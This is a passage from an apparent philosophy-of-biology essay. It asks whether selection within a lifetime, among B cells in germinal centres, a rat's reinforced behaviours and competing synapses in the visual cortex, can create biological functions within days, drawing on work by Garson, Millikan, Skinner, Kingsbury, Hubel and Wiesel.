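Successful cells divide the most, so if every division brought more mutations, most of their descendants would soon have worse antibodies. Pae and colleagues calculated that after ten divisions at the standard mutation rate, only about 18 of a cell's 1,024 descendants would still have its original sequence in one of the antibody's two chains. But in 12 germinal centres that had each been taken over by a single cell's descendants, about a third of the sampled cells still had that cell's original sequence.

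They then gave some B cells extra T-cell help, which made them divide rapidly. Mutation stopped for the first two days and then resumed at close to the normal rate. This seems to be because mutation happens during a short resting phase between divisions, which rapidly dividing cells skip until their last division in the dark zone. Pae and colleagues think a few mutations may still occur during the rapid divisions, since a complete stop would have left more identical cells than they found.

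In *Regulated somatic hypermutation enhances antibody affinity maturation*, Merkenschlager, Pyo and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in mice given either SARS-CoV-2 vaccines or a standard test antigen. Cells with better antibodies divided more but mutated less at each division. In *Human antibody heavy chain variable region exon interacts with the 3′ regulatory region*, Guan, Mikhova and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence in human lymphoma cells of a chromosomal structure in which the mutations take place.

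The pause matters for functions because traits must be inherited to spread by reproduction. B cells inherit their antibodies most faithfully when they are multiplying fastest.

### Why the traditional theory needs no extension here

Garson wrote in 2012 that antibody selection would fit Millikan's account "without modification". B cells satisfy even the strong theory Buller described. Their descendants inherit their antibody genes, cells with different versions live in the same germinal centre, and some leave more descendants partly because their receptors bind better. After a round or two of selection, a receptor is a copy of earlier receptors that bound the antigen, and exists because they did. By Millikan's definition, binding that antigen is its direct proper function.

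Even the traditional theory implies that selection among antibody-producing cells can create functions within days, contrary to the timescale objection's assumption that this takes a long history. Someone could defend the assumption by counting only selection among whole organisms, as many philosophers did. But they would need a reason to exclude selection among cells, and the reason can't be that cells lack offspring, inheritance or rivals.

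As Conley's argument suggests, a matured antibody can also have a derived function, since the immune system evolved to produce antibodies that fit whatever gets into the body. But the antibody still has its direct function, because selection among cells also explains why it is there.

Garson's extension is needed only where nothing makes copies. In *Neural Darwinism*, the neuroscientist Edelman (1993) applied immunology's contrast between instruction and selection to the brain, but held that experience strengthens some populations of synapses over others rather than reproducing them.

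### What has the function, and what counts as malfunction

Garson describes antibodies as replicating in the bloodstream, but strictly speaking it is the B cells that reproduce. Antibodies can still have functions. Hearts don't copy themselves either, but animals with hearts have offspring with hearts. The B cell corresponds to the animal and the binding site to the heart, so the binding site is the best candidate for having the new function. A cell line is more like a lineage of zebras, which flourishes because of its members' traits and need not have a function of its own. The immune system as a whole did not compete with other immune systems inside the body, so its functions come from evolution.

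Selection in the germinal centre favours binding the antigen and presenting it to T cells, and protecting the animal is a different effect. The mice in DeWitt's experiment had nothing to fear from a chicken protein, but their B cells still acquired receptors with the function of binding it. An antibody may likewise bind a part of a virus where it does nothing to stop the infection. It then performs the function it got from selection among cells but not the protective function it inherits from the immune system. (The two can also conflict, as when B cells multiply because they bind the body's own tissue.)

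Not every mutation in a matured antibody has a function. DeWitt and colleagues found that some changes became common early because they occur easily, even though they did not improve binding. Another change greatly reduced the amount of antibody on the cell surface, but selection favoured it because it improved binding. The reduction is therefore a side effect, like the weight of the polar bear's coat.

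A new function needs at least one round of selection to arise. Zuo, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic hypermutation unlocks antibody specificities beyond the primary repertoire*, found that mutation can produce antibodies for antigens that none of the original ones recognised. Binding the new antigen is not yet the direct function of the first such binding site, just as the benefit of any useful new mutation is not yet its function. It can become the function of descendant binding sites if they multiply because they bind the antigen.

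Whitney and Tanford's anti-DNP fragments clearly malfunctioned while they were unfolded. They could not bind DNP, but binding it was still their proper function because of the history of the cells that made them. The fragments of ordinary globulin could not bind DNP either, but they were not malfunctioning, since they had no such history. Similarly, a mutation in a germinal centre often leaves a new cell unable to bind the antigen that its ancestors bound. Its binding site malfunctions, and the cell usually dies without descendants.

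A virus can also change so that an antibody no longer fits it. The infection may then return, but the antibody isn't malfunctioning, because it can still bind the old form of the virus, which is what selection favoured it for.

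## A rewarded lever press and selection among behaviours

A hungry rat in a small box sniffs the corners, grooms itself, rears up against the wall and eventually leans on a lever, which drops a food pellet into a tray. After a few repetitions, the rat spends much of its time pressing the lever and less time sniffing and rearing. If the experimenter disconnects the feeder, pressing gradually becomes rare again. Psychologists call this process, in which the consequences of an act change how often the animal performs it, operant conditioning. A consequence that makes an act more frequent is a reinforcer.

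Natural selection never favoured lever pressing, since the rat's ancestors had no levers. Yet this rat keeps pressing because pressing brings food. If that explanation gives the proper function of pressing, the function may be less than an hour old.

Researchers can also watch the whole history. In his American Scientist article *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner describes a pen that moves across a paper tape and steps a short distance at each response, so a steeper line means a faster rate of response. Nobody has followed competing connections in the reading area of a child's brain in this way.

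### Skinner's comparison with evolution

*The Behavior of Organisms* (Skinner, 1938) reported the early experiments without calling the process selection. By 1953 Skinner was comparing new forms of behaviour with mutations (reprinted in B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014). Reinforcement selects some behaviours and discards others, much as mutations survive or disappear depending on their consequences.

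Skinner (1981) argued in *Selection by Consequences* that evolution, operant conditioning and the development of cultures all involve the same kind of causation, in which past consequences explain what exists now. This extends Ayala's reasoning about adaptations to the behaviour of a single animal. On this view, the rat presses the lever because earlier presses brought food, not because of the pellet it is about to get.

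Skinner denied that the consequences of a behaviour are "what the behavior is now for". He wanted to rule out future goals as causes of present behaviour. Selected-effects theorists also reject such causes, but they add that past consequences determine what a behaviour is for. No experiment on rats could establish this further claim. The case for it is Garson's parity argument that whatever persuades us that natural selection creates functions should also persuade us that selection among behaviours does.

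The distinction between functions and side effects seems to carry over to a rewarded lever press. Pressing the lever makes a click and exercises the rat's forelegs, but these are side effects because neither makes the rat press more often. The rat presses instead of rearing because pressing has brought food, so bringing food is the function of pressing. If a rat with an injured paw pushes too weakly to work the lever, its pressing still has that function but can't perform it, so it malfunctions. If the experimenter disconnects the feeder, a healthy rat's pressing also fails to bring food, but it doesn't malfunction, just as an antibody doesn't malfunction when a virus changes.

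Now suppose a timer delivers food whatever the rat does, and the first few pellets happen to arrive just after the rat turns in a circle. The rat may begin to turn more often. Turning does not have the function of producing food, because it never produced any. Garson says trial-and-error learning requires only that a behaviour be correlated with a reward. But his definition of a function refers to what a trait's activity contributed, so a function seems to require more than a coincidence.

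Skinner called operant conditioning "selection in progress" and compared it to a hundred million years of natural selection squeezed into a very short period. In another passage, quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Verbal Behavior* (2026), the two processes resemble each other "except for enormous differences in time scales". The speed is an advantage for experimenters. Biologists explaining a complicated organ have to reconstruct its simpler predecessors, whereas a psychologist can produce a complicated act by arranging the stages. The experimenter might first give the rat food for facing the lever, then only for approaching it, then only for touching it, and finally only for pressing it. Each stage depends on the variation left by the one before, as it did when Ayala's bacteria were exposed first to the drug and then to the lack of histidine.

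In 2001 the philosopher David Hull, the immunologist Rodney Langman and the behaviour analyst Sigrid Glenn proposed a general account of selection meant to cover evolution, immunity and behaviour. It requires repeated cycles of copying, variation and interaction with the environment, in which the interaction causes some variants to leave more copies than others. B cells fit this easily. In the rat's case, the variants are its different acts and the interaction is what each act brings about in the box, but it is unclear whether the acts are copied. Garson notes that the account excludes selection among synapses because synapses do not replicate. By the same reasoning, it can include the rat's acts only if repeating an act is a way of copying it.

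Heschl (2001), in *Natural selection and metaphors of "selection"*, replied that true selection always involves living organisms that propagate or disappear, and classed operant learning as internal reorganisation. That may be a good way to use the term "natural selection", but Heschl also treats somatic mutation, the source of the improved antibodies in a germinal centre, as mere rearrangement inside an organism. Garson can concede the term, because a definition of natural selection gives no reason why reorganisation of this sort can't explain a behaviour by its effects.

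### A simulated population of behaviours

Jack McDowell, a psychologist at Emory University, turned the comparison into a computer program. In the model he published in 2004, a simulated animal has a population of 100 potential behaviours. Each is a number from 0 to 1,023, written as ten binary digits that serve as its genes. At every step the program picks one behaviour at random and the animal performs it. Numbers in a certain range count as pressing the lever.

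If the behaviour brings food, the program is more likely to choose behaviours with similar numbers as parents of the next population. Otherwise, it chooses parents at random. Each offspring gets some of its digits from one parent and the rest from another, some offspring mutate, and the new population replaces the old. Pressing becomes common because behaviours with numbers in the rewarded range leave more descendants.

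One test of the model is whether its animals obey the matching law, which the psychologist Richard Herrnstein found in pigeons in 1961. Suppose a rat has two levers, and each makes a pellet available at irregular intervals for the next press to collect. According to the law, the rat divides its presses in the same proportion as the food it gets:

left presses ÷ all presses = food from the left ÷ all food.

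If the left lever yields 60 pellets an hour and the right one 20, the left supplies three quarters of the food. Out of 1,000 presses, 750 should therefore be on the left.

Real animals often fall somewhat short of this, which psychologists call undermatching. A more general version of the law allows for it with an exponent *a*:

left presses ÷ right presses = (food from the left ÷ food from the right)^*a*.

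With *a* = 1 this is the original law. With *a* = 0.8, a food ratio of 3 to 1 produces a pressing ratio of only about 2.4 to 1, or about 707 left presses out of 1,000. McDowell and Caron (2007), in *Undermatching is an emergent property of selection by consequences*, found that the simulated animals also undermatch, although none of the program's rules specifies this. Kulubekova (2012), in *Computational Model of Selection by Consequences*, later tested how the animals' preferences change when they have two alternatives, and took the results as strong evidence that adaptive behaviour is a product of selection.

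The simulation shows that selection among behaviours could produce the rates that psychologists observe, but it is weaker evidence that selection does produce them. In a germinal centre, researchers can examine the dividing cells and sequence their mutated genes. Nobody has found 100 potential behaviours with binary genes in a rat, and a quite different mechanism might produce the same division of presses.

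*The non-Darwinian evolution of behavers and behaviors* (Killeen, 2018) proposes that non-Darwinian processes may be better models of competition among an animal's responses. One such process in genetics is random drift, where a variant becomes common by chance. If pressing became common by drift, its effects would not explain its frequency, and it would have no function. The experimenter can test for drift by giving food for another act instead, such as pulling a chain. If pulling then becomes frequent and pressing declines, and this happens in rat after rat, the food caused the change. That conclusion holds whether or not McDowell's program resembles anything in the brain.

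### Variation and the Price equation

The psychologists Matthias Borgstede and Frank Eggert developed a formal version that doesn't use simulated genes. They start from the Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970. It divides the change in the average value of a trait in a population into two parts. The first is the covariance between the trait and fitness, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness. The second covers every other source of change.

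Borgstede and Eggert apply this to how much of a behaviour an animal produces on different occasions. As *Behavioral selection in structured populations* summarises the result, the part of the change due to selection is

change in average behaviour = marginal value of the reinforcer × variance of the behaviour.

The marginal value is how much an extra unit of the behaviour adds, by way of the reinforcer, to the animal's expected evolutionary fitness.

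For a simple illustration, suppose a rat presses two, four and six times in three separate minutes and gets one, two and three pellets. Its average is four presses a minute. Suppose also that each minute influences later behaviour according to how much food it brought, with weights of 0.8, 1 and 1.2. The new average is

(0.8 × 2 + 1 × 4 + 1.2 × 6) ÷ 3 ≈ 4.27.

The formula gives the same increase. Each press brings half a pellet, and each extra pellet adds 0.2 to the weight, so the marginal value of a press is 0.1. The variance of two, four and six is about 2.67. Multiplying this by 0.1 gives an increase of about 0.27. If the rat had pressed four times every minute, the variance would have been zero and the average would have stayed at four, however much food the rat got.

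The Price equation can't prove that learning is a kind of selection, because it is a mathematical identity that holds for almost any change in an average. The case for the model therefore depends on what it explains. *Why Do Individuals Seek Information?* uses the model to argue that animals seem to seek information because reinforcement is a selection process, which makes their behaviour fit their surroundings without information being their goal.

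The formula does show that food selects nothing unless the rat's behaviour varies. This matters for the version of the timescale objection based on missing variants. A rat supplies variants by doing different things, and a language model in reinforcement learning can supply them by giving different answers to the same question.

The model also connects reinforcers to evolution. Food reinforces pressing because food has helped animals survive and reproduce. This connection can fail. Skinner pointed out that animals will eat unhealthy foods that reinforce eating, and drug taking is a more extreme example. In these cases, the behaviour is there because of its reinforcing effect, even if it harms the animal.

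### Whether a press copies an earlier press

Millikan thinks that trial-and-error learning creates direct proper functions. This depends on her view that repetition is a kind of copying, in which one instance of a behaviour copies an earlier instance much as one stretch of DNA copies another. The rat's latest press would then be a copy of earlier presses, and would exist because they brought food.

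Garson thinks it may be more accurate to say that the rat has several dispositions, such as to press the lever, to rear and to groom, and that the disposition to press lasts while the others fade. In that case nothing copies itself, but the disposition to press still has a direct function under the generalized theory.

Skinner's remarks support Garson's description. In a passage quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 5*, Skinner objects to saying that reinforcement strengthens the response it follows, since that response is already over. Reinforcement changes the probability of later responses of the same class. In 1981 Skinner also contrasted traits and cultural practices, which pass from one generation to the next, with reinforced behaviour, which is transmitted "only in the sense of remaining part of the repertoire of the individual", a phrase close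 to a definition of retention.

It doesn't refute Millikan, though. The philosopher Justine Kingsbury suggested in 2008 that if B is a copy of A, then A and B share some properties, A causes B to exist, and B would have lacked some of those properties if A had lacked them. A later lever press can meet these conditions. It resembles the first press, it happens because the first press brought food, and it would not have pushed the lever if the first press hadn't. Kingsbury warns that the conditions are not sufficient. Last week's food may have given you the energy to find this week's, but the food in your stomach now is not a copy of last week's food.

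Whether the later press is a copy doesn't matter to the timescale objection. If it is a copy, it has a direct function on Millikan's theory, and if it only expresses a disposition that outlasted its rivals, that disposition has a direct function on Garson's. Either way, selection created the function within a few hours at most. Someone could avoid this result only by requiring copying and also denying that repeated behaviours are copies. Even then, pressing could have a derived function, since the capacity to learn from consequences evolved because it fitted animals' behaviour to their surroundings.

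Garson insists that the reinforcement be differential. He complains that Papineau and Godfrey-Smith, who also wanted learning to create functions, did not distinguish between strengthening something because of its consequences and strengthening it over something else. A nervous habit such as scratching might irritate the skin and so lead to more scratching. It would then sustain itself, as Boorse's leaking hose does, without necessarily being strengthened over any other behaviour. The rat's lever press does compete with other behaviours, because the rat has limited time and one body, and can't groom or rear while pressing the lever. Its behaviours therefore affect one another's prospects, which is what Garson requires of a population.

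### Kingsbury's objections

Kingsbury, arguing against Papineau, conceded that operant conditioning may well be a selection process. Papineau had hoped that selection during learning would give proper functions to beliefs about things too new for evolution to have shaped those beliefs.

We acquire many beliefs in ways other than trial and error. You might learn from a book that Paris is the capital of France. You would forget the typeface and the position of the words on the page, but you may never have had any rival beliefs about the French capital to discard. Kingsbury is surely right about this, and Garson agrees that trial and error is neither the only way animals acquire behaviours nor necessarily the most important one.

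She also rejects Papineau's main example, in which adults respond encouragingly when a child says "blue" while pointing at something blue. Infants can sort things by colour at four months, long before anyone can encourage them for using colour words. So the encouragement could at most strengthen a belief about what the word means, and children learn their vocabulary without it. This objection counts against an account of beliefs but doesn't extend to the rat's lever press, which does depend on the pellets.

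A third case is much more like the rat's. Kingsbury imagines a gardener who spends five years learning to grow good tomatoes. The gardener tries two varieties and abandons the worse one, then makes some of the soil more acidic and some less. The more acidic soil works better, so the gardener adds nutrients to it, gets excellent tomatoes, and sticks with this method. We could treat each hypothesis about the tomatoes as an organism whose offspring are modified versions of it. But then the hypothesis the gardener ends up believing leaves no offspring and succeeds by lasting.

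This is awkward only if selection requires reproduction, as Kingsbury thinks it does. On Garson's theory, a hypothesis can get a function by outlasting its rivals, because the gardener acts on only a few at a time and the success of one is a reason to drop the others. Kingsbury also considers treating each year's planting as a copy of the last. One planting does not seem to cause the next, since the gardener's standing belief causes both, but she points out that the same would be true of a pigeon's pecks. It would also be true of hearts, the standard example of things with functions, since your mother's heart did not directly produce yours. She concludes that trial-and-error learning may sometimes be selection, provided someone can specify what reproduces.

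So her demand for copying is the only one of her objections that applies to the lever press. She requires copying because harder rocks on a beach outlast softer ones, yet their hardness is not for anything. This example counts against basing functions on retention in general, but it is weaker against the rat's behaviours because they compete for the rat's time, while scattered rocks don't compete for anything.

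Her last objection is that even if selection gave functions to our concepts, it would not thereby give functions to the beliefs we compose from them. For example, a handle, a cog and a blade from different devices might come together by accident and form something that opens cans. The handle would be for turning the cog, the cog for turning the blade, and the blade for cutting, but the whole thing would not be for anything.

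A lever press has a function if selection favoured the press as a whole, but training doesn't automatically give a function to a combination of acts that the rat learned separately. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food and, separately, to pull a chain for water. One day it does both in quick succession, and a door opens. Each act has its own function, but opening the door is not yet the function of the sequence. It could become the function if the rat came to repeat the sequence because it opened the door, since selection would then have acted on the whole sequence for that effect.

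### When the behaviours compete but the synapses do not

Learning to press a lever must change something in the rat's brain. If the learning only strengthens connections that the rat uses, as may happen in the reading area of the human brain, pressing might seem to have no new function under Garson's theory.

But a behaviour can undergo selection even if the neural connections that produce it do not. Garson defines trial and error without mentioning any specific mechanism. In this definition, an animal tries several behaviours in a situation, and one recurs more often than the others because it goes with a reward. Skinner's account did not depend on a particular brain mechanism either. In 1981 he wrote that the physical basis of operant conditioning had "yet to be discovered".

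Behaviours can compete with one another even when none of the connections driving them weakens or disappears. Suppose a rat has four possible acts, each driven by its own connection, and the chance of each act is the strength of its connection divided by the total strength of all four. Every connection starts with a strength of 1, so each act has a chance of 25%. Pressing the lever brings food, and its connection grows to 5 while the others stay at 1. Pressing now has a chance of 62.5%, and each of the other acts has a chance of 12.5%. The other three acts became rarer because they compete with pressing for the rat's time, and pressing brought food.

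The disposition to press depends on how the strengths of all four connections compare, so it isn't identical with the strengthened connection. If the other three connections also grew to 5, the chance of pressing would fall back to 25%, even though the connection for pressing had not changed. Because the disposition and the connection are different things, one can have the function while the other lacks it, without contradiction.

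A better objection is that the connections interact indirectly, because the more often the rat presses, the fewer chances the other connections get to drive an act and grow. Whether that makes them a population depends on whether Garson would count having fewer chances to grow as being less likely to last. In the example, the unused connections last just as long as the used one, so on a strict reading there is no selection among the connections.

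Selection can also act on both the behaviour and the synapse. Garson describes a model that the neurophysiologist J. Z. Young developed in the 1960s from work on learning in cephalopods, such as octopuses. Different synapses at first produce different behaviours more or less at random. When a behaviour succeeds, a signal strengthens the synapse that controls it and weakens or eliminates the synapses that control contrary behaviours. If the rat learned this way, the food would have selected both the act of pressing and the synapse that produces it, and each could have a direct function. If use merely strengthened the synapse, only the disposition to press would gain a direct function from the training. A researcher would have to look inside the brain to tell which had happened, because the rat's record of lever presses could be the same in both cases.

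## Competing synapses in the visual cortex

A kitten that spends its first three months with one eye closed is blind in that eye when the lids open. The eye still works, but most cells in the kitten's visual cortex now respond only to the other eye. Neuroscientists have traced this change to particular synapses and their incoming axons, the fibres that carry a nerve cell's signals to other cells. So they can look for selection among synapses directly, instead of guessing at it from behaviour, as with the rat's lever presses.

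David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered the effect in the early 1960s. Wiesel recalled in his Nobel lecture, *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment* (1981), that they were influenced by children born with cataracts, who often still see badly after surgery. Hubel and Wiesel sewed one eye shut and kept the other open as a control. Later they recorded from single cells in the visual cortex while stimulating each eye in turn. In a normal cat, about 80% of these cells respond to both eyes. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* reports that only 1 of 84 cells responded to the closed eye in their early work, and 7% did in another experiment after three months of closure.

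Signals from the eyes pass through a relay in the thalamus on their way to the cortex. When Hubel and Wiesel closed one eye of infant monkeys, the relay cells for that eye shrank, but their number was normal and they responded briskly to signals from the eye. The damage was therefore in the connections from the relay to the cortex. To see these connections, the researchers injected one eye with a radioactive tracer that travelled along the pathway. In a normal monkey, the axons serving the two eyes end in the cortex in alternating stripes about half a millimetre wide. In the deprived monkeys, the open eye's stripes had expanded into much of the closed eye's territory, so most of the affected cortical cells had switched to the open eye rather than fallen silent.

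Closing an adult's eye has no such effect, but in monkeys less than six weeks old a few days are enough. In one monkey, Hubel and Wiesel closed an eye from the 21st to the 30th day of life. After four more years with both eyes open, most of the cells they tested still did not respond to that eye. The change is reversible only early in life. If they opened the closed eye at three weeks and closed the other one, nearly all the cells switched to the eye closed first, but the same exchange at one year had no effect.

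### Competition rather than disuse

The simplest explanation would be that connections wither when they carry no signals. In that case, closing both eyes should produce cortical cells that respond to neither. Hubel and Wiesel tried this, and the cells responded readily to both eyes. Kittens kept most of their binocular cells, the ones that respond to either eye. Monkeys lost most of theirs, but some cells still responded to one eye and some to the other. (Garson describes the kittens as reared in the dark. Hubel and Wiesel in fact sewed both eyes shut, because total darkness was hard to arrange, though rearing animals in the dark is also less damaging than closing one eye.)

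After many months with both eyes closed, a considerable fraction of the cells responded weakly or not at all, so disuse does some harm. But disuse can't explain why a closed eye loses so much more when the other eye is open.

The neuroscientist Guillery made the comparison within a single animal. Part of the relay in the thalamus receives signals from only one eye. In kittens with one eye closed, the closed eye's cells stayed a normal size in that part and shrank elsewhere. Guillery then destroyed a small patch of the open eye's retina. The closed eye's cells for the same part of the visual field now stayed a normal size too, while the cells around them shrank. All these cells were deprived of normal vision, but only those competing with active cells from the open eye shrank.

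Synapses from the two eyes can also support each other. Hubel and Wiesel cut an eye muscle in infant monkeys so that the eyes pointed in different directions. Three of the four monkeys could see sharply with either eye, but they had almost no cells that responded to both eyes. Synapses from different eyes apparently last on the same cell only if they are often active at the same time.

The changes happen quickly. In 1993 Antonella Antonini and Michael Stryker examined single axons in kittens with one eye closed. Garson reports that after only six or seven days, the closed eye's axons were shorter and had fewer branches than the open eye's. The open eye's axons had grown longer and more branched than those of a normal kitten.

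Zhou, Lai and Gan (2017), in *Monocular deprivation induces dendritic spine elimination in the developing mouse visual cortex*, found the same difference between closing one eye and closing both at the level of single synapses. They followed dendritic spines, the small bumps on a receiving cell where most excitatory synapses sit. Closing one eye of four-week-old mice for three days increased spine loss, but closing both eyes did not.

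Yu, Gutu and colleagues (2025), in *Activity-dependent synapse elimination requires caspase-3 activation*, identified part of the mechanism. They injected the eyes of mouse embryos with a virus that made the eye's nerve cells produce a component of tetanus toxin, which stops synapses from releasing their transmitter. Five days after birth, they looked in the thalamus for active caspase-3, an enzyme best known for helping cells self-destruct. Silencing one eye greatly increased the enzyme's activity next to the silent synapses. Silencing both eyes produced much less activity, and the level was not significantly different from normal. In mice without the enzyme, most relay cells still had more than three inputs from the eye at 30 days, whereas normal cells most often had two. So a silent synapse is much more likely to trigger its own removal if nearby synapses are active.

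These synapses form the kind of population Garson's theory needs, because the activity of some affects how long others last. Wiesel suggested that an input may last if the cortical cell fires while the input is active. If so, the open eye's synapses survived because they made cortical cells fire in response to what the eye saw. Making those cells fire would then be their direct function, and they would have acquired it in about a week.

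The evidence for selection is much better here than in the reading area, but the function is less novel, because evolution has long favoured synapses that carry visual signals to the cortex. Selection during the kitten's life explains why a particular cortical cell has synapses from the left eye rather than the right.

### What the synapses compete for

According to the usual hypothesis, each cortical cell releases a limited amount of a growth factor, a protein that axons need to maintain their endings. Active axons take up more of it, and the others retract. Garson cites two results that support this. When experimenters infuse extra growth factor, the two eyes' axons do not separate into stripes, which suggests that they no longer have anything to compete for. When experimenters remove the growth factor, the connections from both eyes decay.

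But too much growth factor might disrupt the cortex without relieving any shortage. *Neurotrophin NT-4/5 Promotes Structural Changes in Neurons of the Developing Visual Cortex* (Antonini, Harris and Stryker, 2023) discusses an earlier experiment in which the growth factor NT-4/5 was infused into the cortex of kittens with one eye closed. The infusion preserved the closed eye's connections, and most cells responded to both eyes, but the cells lost their normal preference for lines at particular angles. In the paper's own experiment, the infusion more than doubled the density of dendritic spines, from 0.18 to 0.39 per thousandth of a millimetre. The growth factor may simply have made connections sprout everywhere, whether or not they were useful.

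Experiments on mice count more directly against the hypothesis. Mice that produce two to three times the usual amount of a related growth factor still lose the closed eye's connections. Blocking the receptor through which both growth factors mainly act doesn't prevent the loss either, although it prevents recovery after the eye reopens. According to Antonini and colleagues, strong evidence that these growth factors determine which synapses survive is "still lacking".

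The evidence for competition is the difference between the effects of closing one eye and closing both, so it doesn't depend on this hypothesis. Garson's 2012 definition required only that the synapses affect one another's prospects, but his later definition mentions common resources, so it would help to know what the resource is.

Computer models often represent competition by keeping the total strength of a cell's inputs constant. Suppose a cortical cell has one input from each eye, both with a strength of 5, and one eye is closed. At each step the open eye's input grows by 1, and then both inputs shrink by a factor of 10/11 to bring the total back to 10. After one step their strengths are about 5.5 and 4.5, and after ten steps they are about 8.1 and 1.9. The closed eye's input loses most of its strength only because the other input grows. If both eyes are closed, neither input grows and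 both stay at 5. The rule reproduces the experimental difference, but Garson points out that it doesn't specify what mechanism in the cell keeps the total constant.

Other evidence suggests that neighbouring synapses share a limited resource. In *Dysfunctional synaptic competition at dendritic spines in Fragile X syndrome*, Ramiro-Cortés, Panzarino and colleagues (2026) used light to release transmitter at individual spines in slices of mouse brain, in a pattern that weakens synapses and shrinks spines. When they stimulated two spines on the same branch, usually only one shrank, to about 68% of its original volume. In mice with the mutation behind Fragile X syndrome, whose neurons make too much protein, both spines shrank. The researchers infer that spines normally compete for newly made protein.

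This is not yet evidence of selection in Garson's sense, because the spines were competing to shrink rather than to survive. Both also received the same stimulation, and neither a spine's original size nor its distance from the branch predicted which would shrink. Nothing either spine did is known to have decided the outcome.

### Selection of synapses, neurons and groups

Jean-Pierre Changeux and Antoine Danchin gave the clearest early statement of the theory of synapse selection in 1976. In the first stage, the brain forms a surplus of synapses, largely at random and regardless of how active they are. In the second, activity stabilises some of them and the rest disappear. The two stages repeat in different brain regions and at different ages. Changeux wrote in 1985 that to learn is "to stabilize preestablished synaptic combinations, and to eliminate the surplus."

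Connections in the cerebellum, a region important for coordinating movement, fit this description well. *The ER/Golgi Protein FNDC3B Facilitates Climbing Fibre to Purkinje Cell Synapse Elimination* reports that each of the large Purkinje cells in a newborn mouse receives inputs of similar strength from more than four fibres. One fibre becomes stronger than the others during the first week, and the weaker ones lose their synapses by about the 17th day. *Molecular and Cellular Mechanisms of Synaptogenesis and Synaptic Refinement* adds that weakened synapses tend to disappear unless the activity of neighbouring synapses protects them, so synapses can cooperate as well as compete.

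Edelman applied selection to whole groups of neurons. In his theory, development produces a "primary repertoire" of groups, each with hundreds to thousands of strongly connected cells. The groups differ in their internal wiring, and several can respond to the same stimulus. Experience then strengthens the synapses of the groups whose responses lead to adaptive behaviour, forming a "secondary repertoire" that is more likely to respond to similar stimuli later.

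The evidence is best for selection among synapses, but it is also good for selection among whole neurons, many of which die before birth. If experimenters graft an extra limb onto an embryo, more of its motor neurons survive, and if they remove a limb, fewer do. In chick embryos, a few neurons connect to the wrong eye, and 80 to 90% of these die early in development. Garson reports that competition between neurons is not very controversial, but nobody knows exactly which property helps a neuron win. The surviving neurons may therefore have functions that researchers can't yet identify.

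Edelman's main evidence for groups comes from recordings in the visual cortex of cats. Neighbouring neurons fired together about 40 times a second while a moving bar was in view. This suggests that the neurons act as a group, but it isn't evidence that the group outlasted or outgrew rival groups because of what it did. Garson knows of no well-documented case of group selection, and notes that Edelman himself defended the theory with evidence about synapses. This is a problem for applying Garson's theory to the reading area, because Garson and Papineau needed selection among groups of connections to explain anything that large.

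### Growth without rivals

Connections can also grow through use without displacing others. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that when one cell repeatedly helps make another fire, a physical change makes the first cell more likely to do so again. In the 1990s the neuroscientist Dale Purves argued that brains develop largely through this kind of growth, called neural construction, in which activity builds the circuits that are needed rather than selecting them from a surplus.

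If the two inputs in the earlier example followed only Hebb's rule, the open eye's input would strengthen from 5 to 6, but the closed eye's input would stay at 5.

Garson thinks that construction at best amplifies functions that already exist, because it is a self-sustaining loop like the leak in Boorse's hose. A synapse that is often active becomes stronger, which makes it likely to be active even more often. Nearly every synapse that changes with use sustains itself in this way, so if that were enough for a function, nearly all of them would have one, whatever they did for the animal.

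Construction is not selection among synapses, even when some neurons form more synapses than others. Garson imagines a "gregarious" neuron that readily forms new synapses and a "reserved" one that does not. The gregarious neuron soon has more synapses, but this does not make any of its existing ones last longer. Having so many synapses may make the neuron itself more likely to survive. That would be selection among neurons rather than synapses, though construction would have made it possible.

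A synapse that grew through use can still have a derived function, like the connection in Garson and Papineau's dog. (Gradient descent also changes the strength of connections without removing them, so it raises the same question about direct functions.)

### Crick's objection

Francis Crick complained in 1989 that "almost everybody's theory could be called a theory of synaptic selection". Any explanation of the adult brain's wiring has to say why some synapses form and grow stronger while others weaken or disappear. If that is all selection means, every theory of learning is a theory of selection. Garson saw that this would undermine his account of functions, because almost anything that neurons do together would be one of their functions, including producing an epileptic seizure.

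Garson replies that selection requires a population, and gives an example with four neurons. Neuron A connects to C, and B connects to D. A and C are often active together, so the synapse between them becomes stronger. B and D are not, so their synapse becomes weaker. Because neither synapse affected the other's chances of lasting, he concludes that no selection has taken place.

This shows what evidence would count against selection, which answers the charge that the theory is empty. If Yu and colleagues had found the enzyme just as active with both eyes silent as with one, they would have had no evidence that active synapses affect the removal of silent ones.

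In other cases the evidence is incomplete. *Linking functional and structural dendritic spine remodeling during fear learning and extinction* compares spines that disappeared after animals learned to fear a cue with spines that survived. The survivors had responded to the cue earlier in the experiment, while the others had responded very little. This is differential retention related to what the spines did. But unless the spines affected one another's chances of lasting, they are like the synapses in Garson's example of four neurons.

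Garson's reply becomes less convincing when he allows selection without competition. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to C, and their synapses strengthen each other. C supplies plenty of whatever they need, but A's synapse uses it more efficiently and grows more, without harming B's. Garson counts this as selection because the two synapses interact. But A's synapse did better because it was more efficient, not because of the interaction, and it could have had the same advantage if B had been connected to D instead. It is hard to see why A's synapse should gain a function in one arrangement and not in the other. The visual cortex doesn't raise this difficulty, because the open eye's activity is part of the reason the closed eye's synapses disappear.

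### How much of the brain selection builds

Both sides accept that selection and construction occur, and Antonini and Stryker found axons retracting and growing in the same kittens. They disagree about the relative importance of the two processes. Changeux and Edelman thought nearly all synapse formation was selective, while Purves thought most of it was constructive. Others regard the two processes as complementary or even inseparable.

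Purves and colleagues argued in 1996 that the brain doesn't develop mainly by eliminating surplus synapses, because the number of synapses rises from birth to puberty. But a rising total is compatible with repeated rounds of selection. Suppose a region starts with 100 synapses, and in each round it adds 60 and eliminates 40. After two rounds it has 140, even though it has eliminated 80. Counting synapses at different ages therefore can't settle the dispute.

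Growth and elimination also overlap in time. In *Eye-specific differences in active zone addition during synaptic competition* (2025), Zhang, Vatan and Speer examined a part of the mouse thalamus that one eye eventually dominates. During the first week after birth, that eye formed more complex endings, which release transmitter at several sites, than the other eye did. On the fourth day, at the height of the competition, the eye that was about to lose territory added enough simple synapses to match the dominant eye's density for a time. The surplus was therefore not all in place before the competition began.

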